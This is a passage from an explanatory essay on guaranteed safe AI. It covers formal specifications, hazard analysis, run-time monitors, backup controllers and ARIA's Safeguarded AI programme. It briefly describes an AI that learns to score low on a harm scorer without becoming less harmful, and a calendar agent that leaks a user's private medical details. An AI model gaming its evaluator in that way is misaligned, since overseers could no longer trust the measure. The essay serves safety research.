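Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from an opaque model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

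The developers could train a second model to score each answer for harm and set a limit on the score. The score would be a stand-in, like the running pump at ICI. An AI trained to get low scores may learn to do so without becoming less harmful, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Something similar happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval.

Ordinary scoring errors matter too. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the scorer catches 99% of harmful answers but also flags 1% of harmless ones, only about one flagged answer in 100 will be harmful.

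Rules about actions are more promising. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted form of STPA to derive rules for a simple agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why, although each tool has worked as intended.

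Doshi and colleagues started from losses such as the exposure of private information, and arrived at two rules that software could check:

- An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent must directly send one email to every attendee.

The first rule bans an action in a particular context, and the second restricts the order of actions. Software outside the agent would intercept each use of a tool, then allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the agent in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of actions up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

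Much of the difficulty is now in deciding what counts as "private". The software can block private information only if someone or something has labelled it correctly. Telling people that a meeting moved because of "clinic, 12 pm" may reveal as much as naming a disease. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to supply labels and the agent to ask the user when a label is "unsure". They deliberately chose a narrow agent because the wide scope of a general-purpose one makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

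Other researchers have developed more general ways to express and enforce such rules. *Soteria* (2026) treats a rule as a formula about the agent's whole sequence of tool calls, and adds a condition that must hold before each tool runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system, AGENT-C, achieved 100% conformance and no harm on several benchmarks by enforcing rules about order and timing as agents chose their actions. This is good evidence that software can make an agent keep rules, but it doesn't show that the rules cover every harm users care about.

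A system-level property is harder to write for the assistant than for the reactor, because the system includes the assistant's users and everyone who reads its output. Run-time checks can still detect when specific assumptions are false. For example, before Anthropic's security tests, a program that tried to reach an outside address would have shown that the supposed simulation was connected to the internet.

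### From a hazard or a wish to a formula

Even a short rule can be hard to translate. If a meeting has three attendees, the second email cannot "directly" follow the change to the calendar, because the first email comes in between, so a programmer has to decide what the rule means. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary language into temporal logic, notes that a formal guarantee is only as reliable as this translation. It proposes translating the formula back into ordinary language, which is much easier, and using the result to correct the formula.

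Software can also check a formula against rules that people already trust. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a system whose generated specifications never violated the given safety constraints on several benchmarks. But if those constraints omit a hazard, the generated specification can omit it too.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because nothing else records what the user meant. In one example, an AI wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

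The bans in the reactor example have the same weakness, because an AI that never opened the catalyst valve would obey them all. It would be safe but useless, and managers under pressure to produce may respond by loosening the rules.

Lahiri describes two tests that can reveal such problems before anyone writes the program. A specification should accept examples of correct behaviour and reject versions of them that have been altered to be wrong. Engineers could apply both tests to the reactor by checking whether the rules accept records of good batches and reject the same records when they are changed to show the water arriving a minute late or stopping halfway through. Scenarios from an STPA would be a good source of realistic alterations.

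Asking users about a few well-chosen examples also helps. In a study with 15 professional developers, the tool TiCoder showed them cases where different versions of an AI-written program gave different results, and asked which results were right. The share of programs that developers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study used small benchmark problems, and the developers knew what they wanted. Users who are asked about an unfamiliar chemical reaction might confidently give the wrong answer, as Shell's engineers would have done about ethylbenzene.

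Researchers also use language models to carry out hazard analysis, which introduces new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards include an unlogged call to the language model and a report issued with unresolved errors. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to the specific place in the tool's code that enforces it, which makes it possible to trace that code back to the loss it is meant to prevent.

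### Testing the proponents' replies

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI point out that a specification can express far more than a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues mention rules about probabilities and about what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. The reactor rules use only a small part of what logic can express. But engineers using a richer language must still work out which variables to include. The STPA table for the reactor left out the catalyst already in the vessel, and a more expressive notation would not have corrected that omission.

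Engineers can also carry their doubts about the model into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and the AI provably keeps the specification for n steps if the model is right. The probability that the AI really keeps the specification is then at least

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives 37%. An AI that acts once a second would reach that figure in 17 minutes. For 99% confidence over an eight-hour batch, e would need to be about one in three million.

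The formula gives a minimum, because the model can be wrong without causing a violation. It is also too pessimistic about errors that persist. If there is a 5% chance that the reactor contains a different catalyst from the one in the model, that error is present either throughout the batch or not at all, so it lowers confidence to 95% once rather than at every step. The greater problem is finding a value for e. Engineers at Moerdijk would have given a very small one, because they thought they knew the liquid was inert.

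Engineers can prove that the rules hold across a range of possibilities instead of estimating a probability. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on these methods, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model need not predict an exact temperature if it gives a correct upper limit, such as 50 °C. For the reactor, engineers could model the reaction as giving off anything up to 350 kW. If the condenser can remove 400 kW, the proof covers the whole range. But if they widen the range to 1,000 kW to allow for unknown reactions, the proof fails and the plant can't run, so they still have to decide which possibilities to leave out.

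Safety may be easier to state for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can write a formula for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car must not hit anyone" is fairly clear. Even a clear rule can be hard to enforce. The Cruise taxi's software did not detect that a person was under the car, so it could not have applied even a perfectly worded rule. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that a safeguard for such a system is difficult to build without using AI to perceive the surroundings.

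Conservative rules, which forbid more than necessary, avoid some of this difficulty. Ammann suggests that one could guarantee a virus will not infect people by showing that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies, but checking it would not require simulating a whole human body.

Another conservative rule requires only that a simple backup controller could still bring the plant to safety. The advanced AI runs freely until its next steps might take the plant to a state from which the backup could not recover, and then the backup takes over. This enforces the containment condition directly, because R is the set of states from which the backup can recover. The rule suits the reactor, where the backup can shut the catalyst valve and open the water valve. It suits a robotaxi less well, because no single response is safe everywhere.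 Ammann accepts that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify formally.

The most general reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, developers who rely on tests assume that future use will resemble the tests. This is fair, but an assumption becomes explicit only if somebody thinks of it. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in dependable computer systems, consider assumptions about the environment among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering. They call guaranteed safe AI speculative and would rather surround untrusted AI with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes.

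Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, goes further in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but argues that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world, and that this effort would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also dismisses the idea that useful "whole range" models are feasible, and argues that run-time monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

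The first criticism is largely right, and it is also a reason to do hazard analysis. The last one is overstated. A proof that depends on 300 kW of cooling is valuable as long as the condenser provides that much, so the proof should be paired with a check on the condenser. But the word "guaranteed" can mislead anyone who does not read the conditions.

Two criticisms of the framework are theoretical. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verifier of the usual kind is limited by the amount of information in the cases it checks, however much computing power it has. Engineers can accept this limit if they reject whatever they cannot verify, though they will then reject some safe actions. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) objects that the framework verifies a fixed AI against a fixed model, and so may miss an AI whose mistaken beliefs about the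 world lead it into stable bad behavior. Repeated checks during operation would help if the specification forbids that behavior.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools for this kind of work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

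The programme changed course in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had expected. ARIA therefore expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway, so it stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. It moved £18 million to broadening the programme's mathematical tools instead.

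*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, gives a second reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Software is a good place to start because engineers can often define its inputs and states exactly, so a model of it can match it more closely than a model of a chemical plant matches the plant. There is also a precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

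Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A calculation supports this. If a guarantee depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%. Raising the reliability of the proof from 99.9% to 100% would improve the guarantee's overall reliability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising the probability of each assumption to 99.9% would improve the overall reliability to about 98%.

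The programme is therefore developing ways for people to question specifications, for example by having AI suggest counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also includes run-time monitoring to check whether observations still fit the mathematical model, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommended in 2024. For physical systems, Ammann envisages a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate that covers all three together.

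Specifications also contain choices that mathematics cannot settle, such as how much risk is acceptable. The reactor's owners may accept a limit of one serious release in 10,000 years, while the people who live next to it may not. Ammann wants the people affected to help make these decisions, and the programme is studying how to combine their preferences when they disagree.
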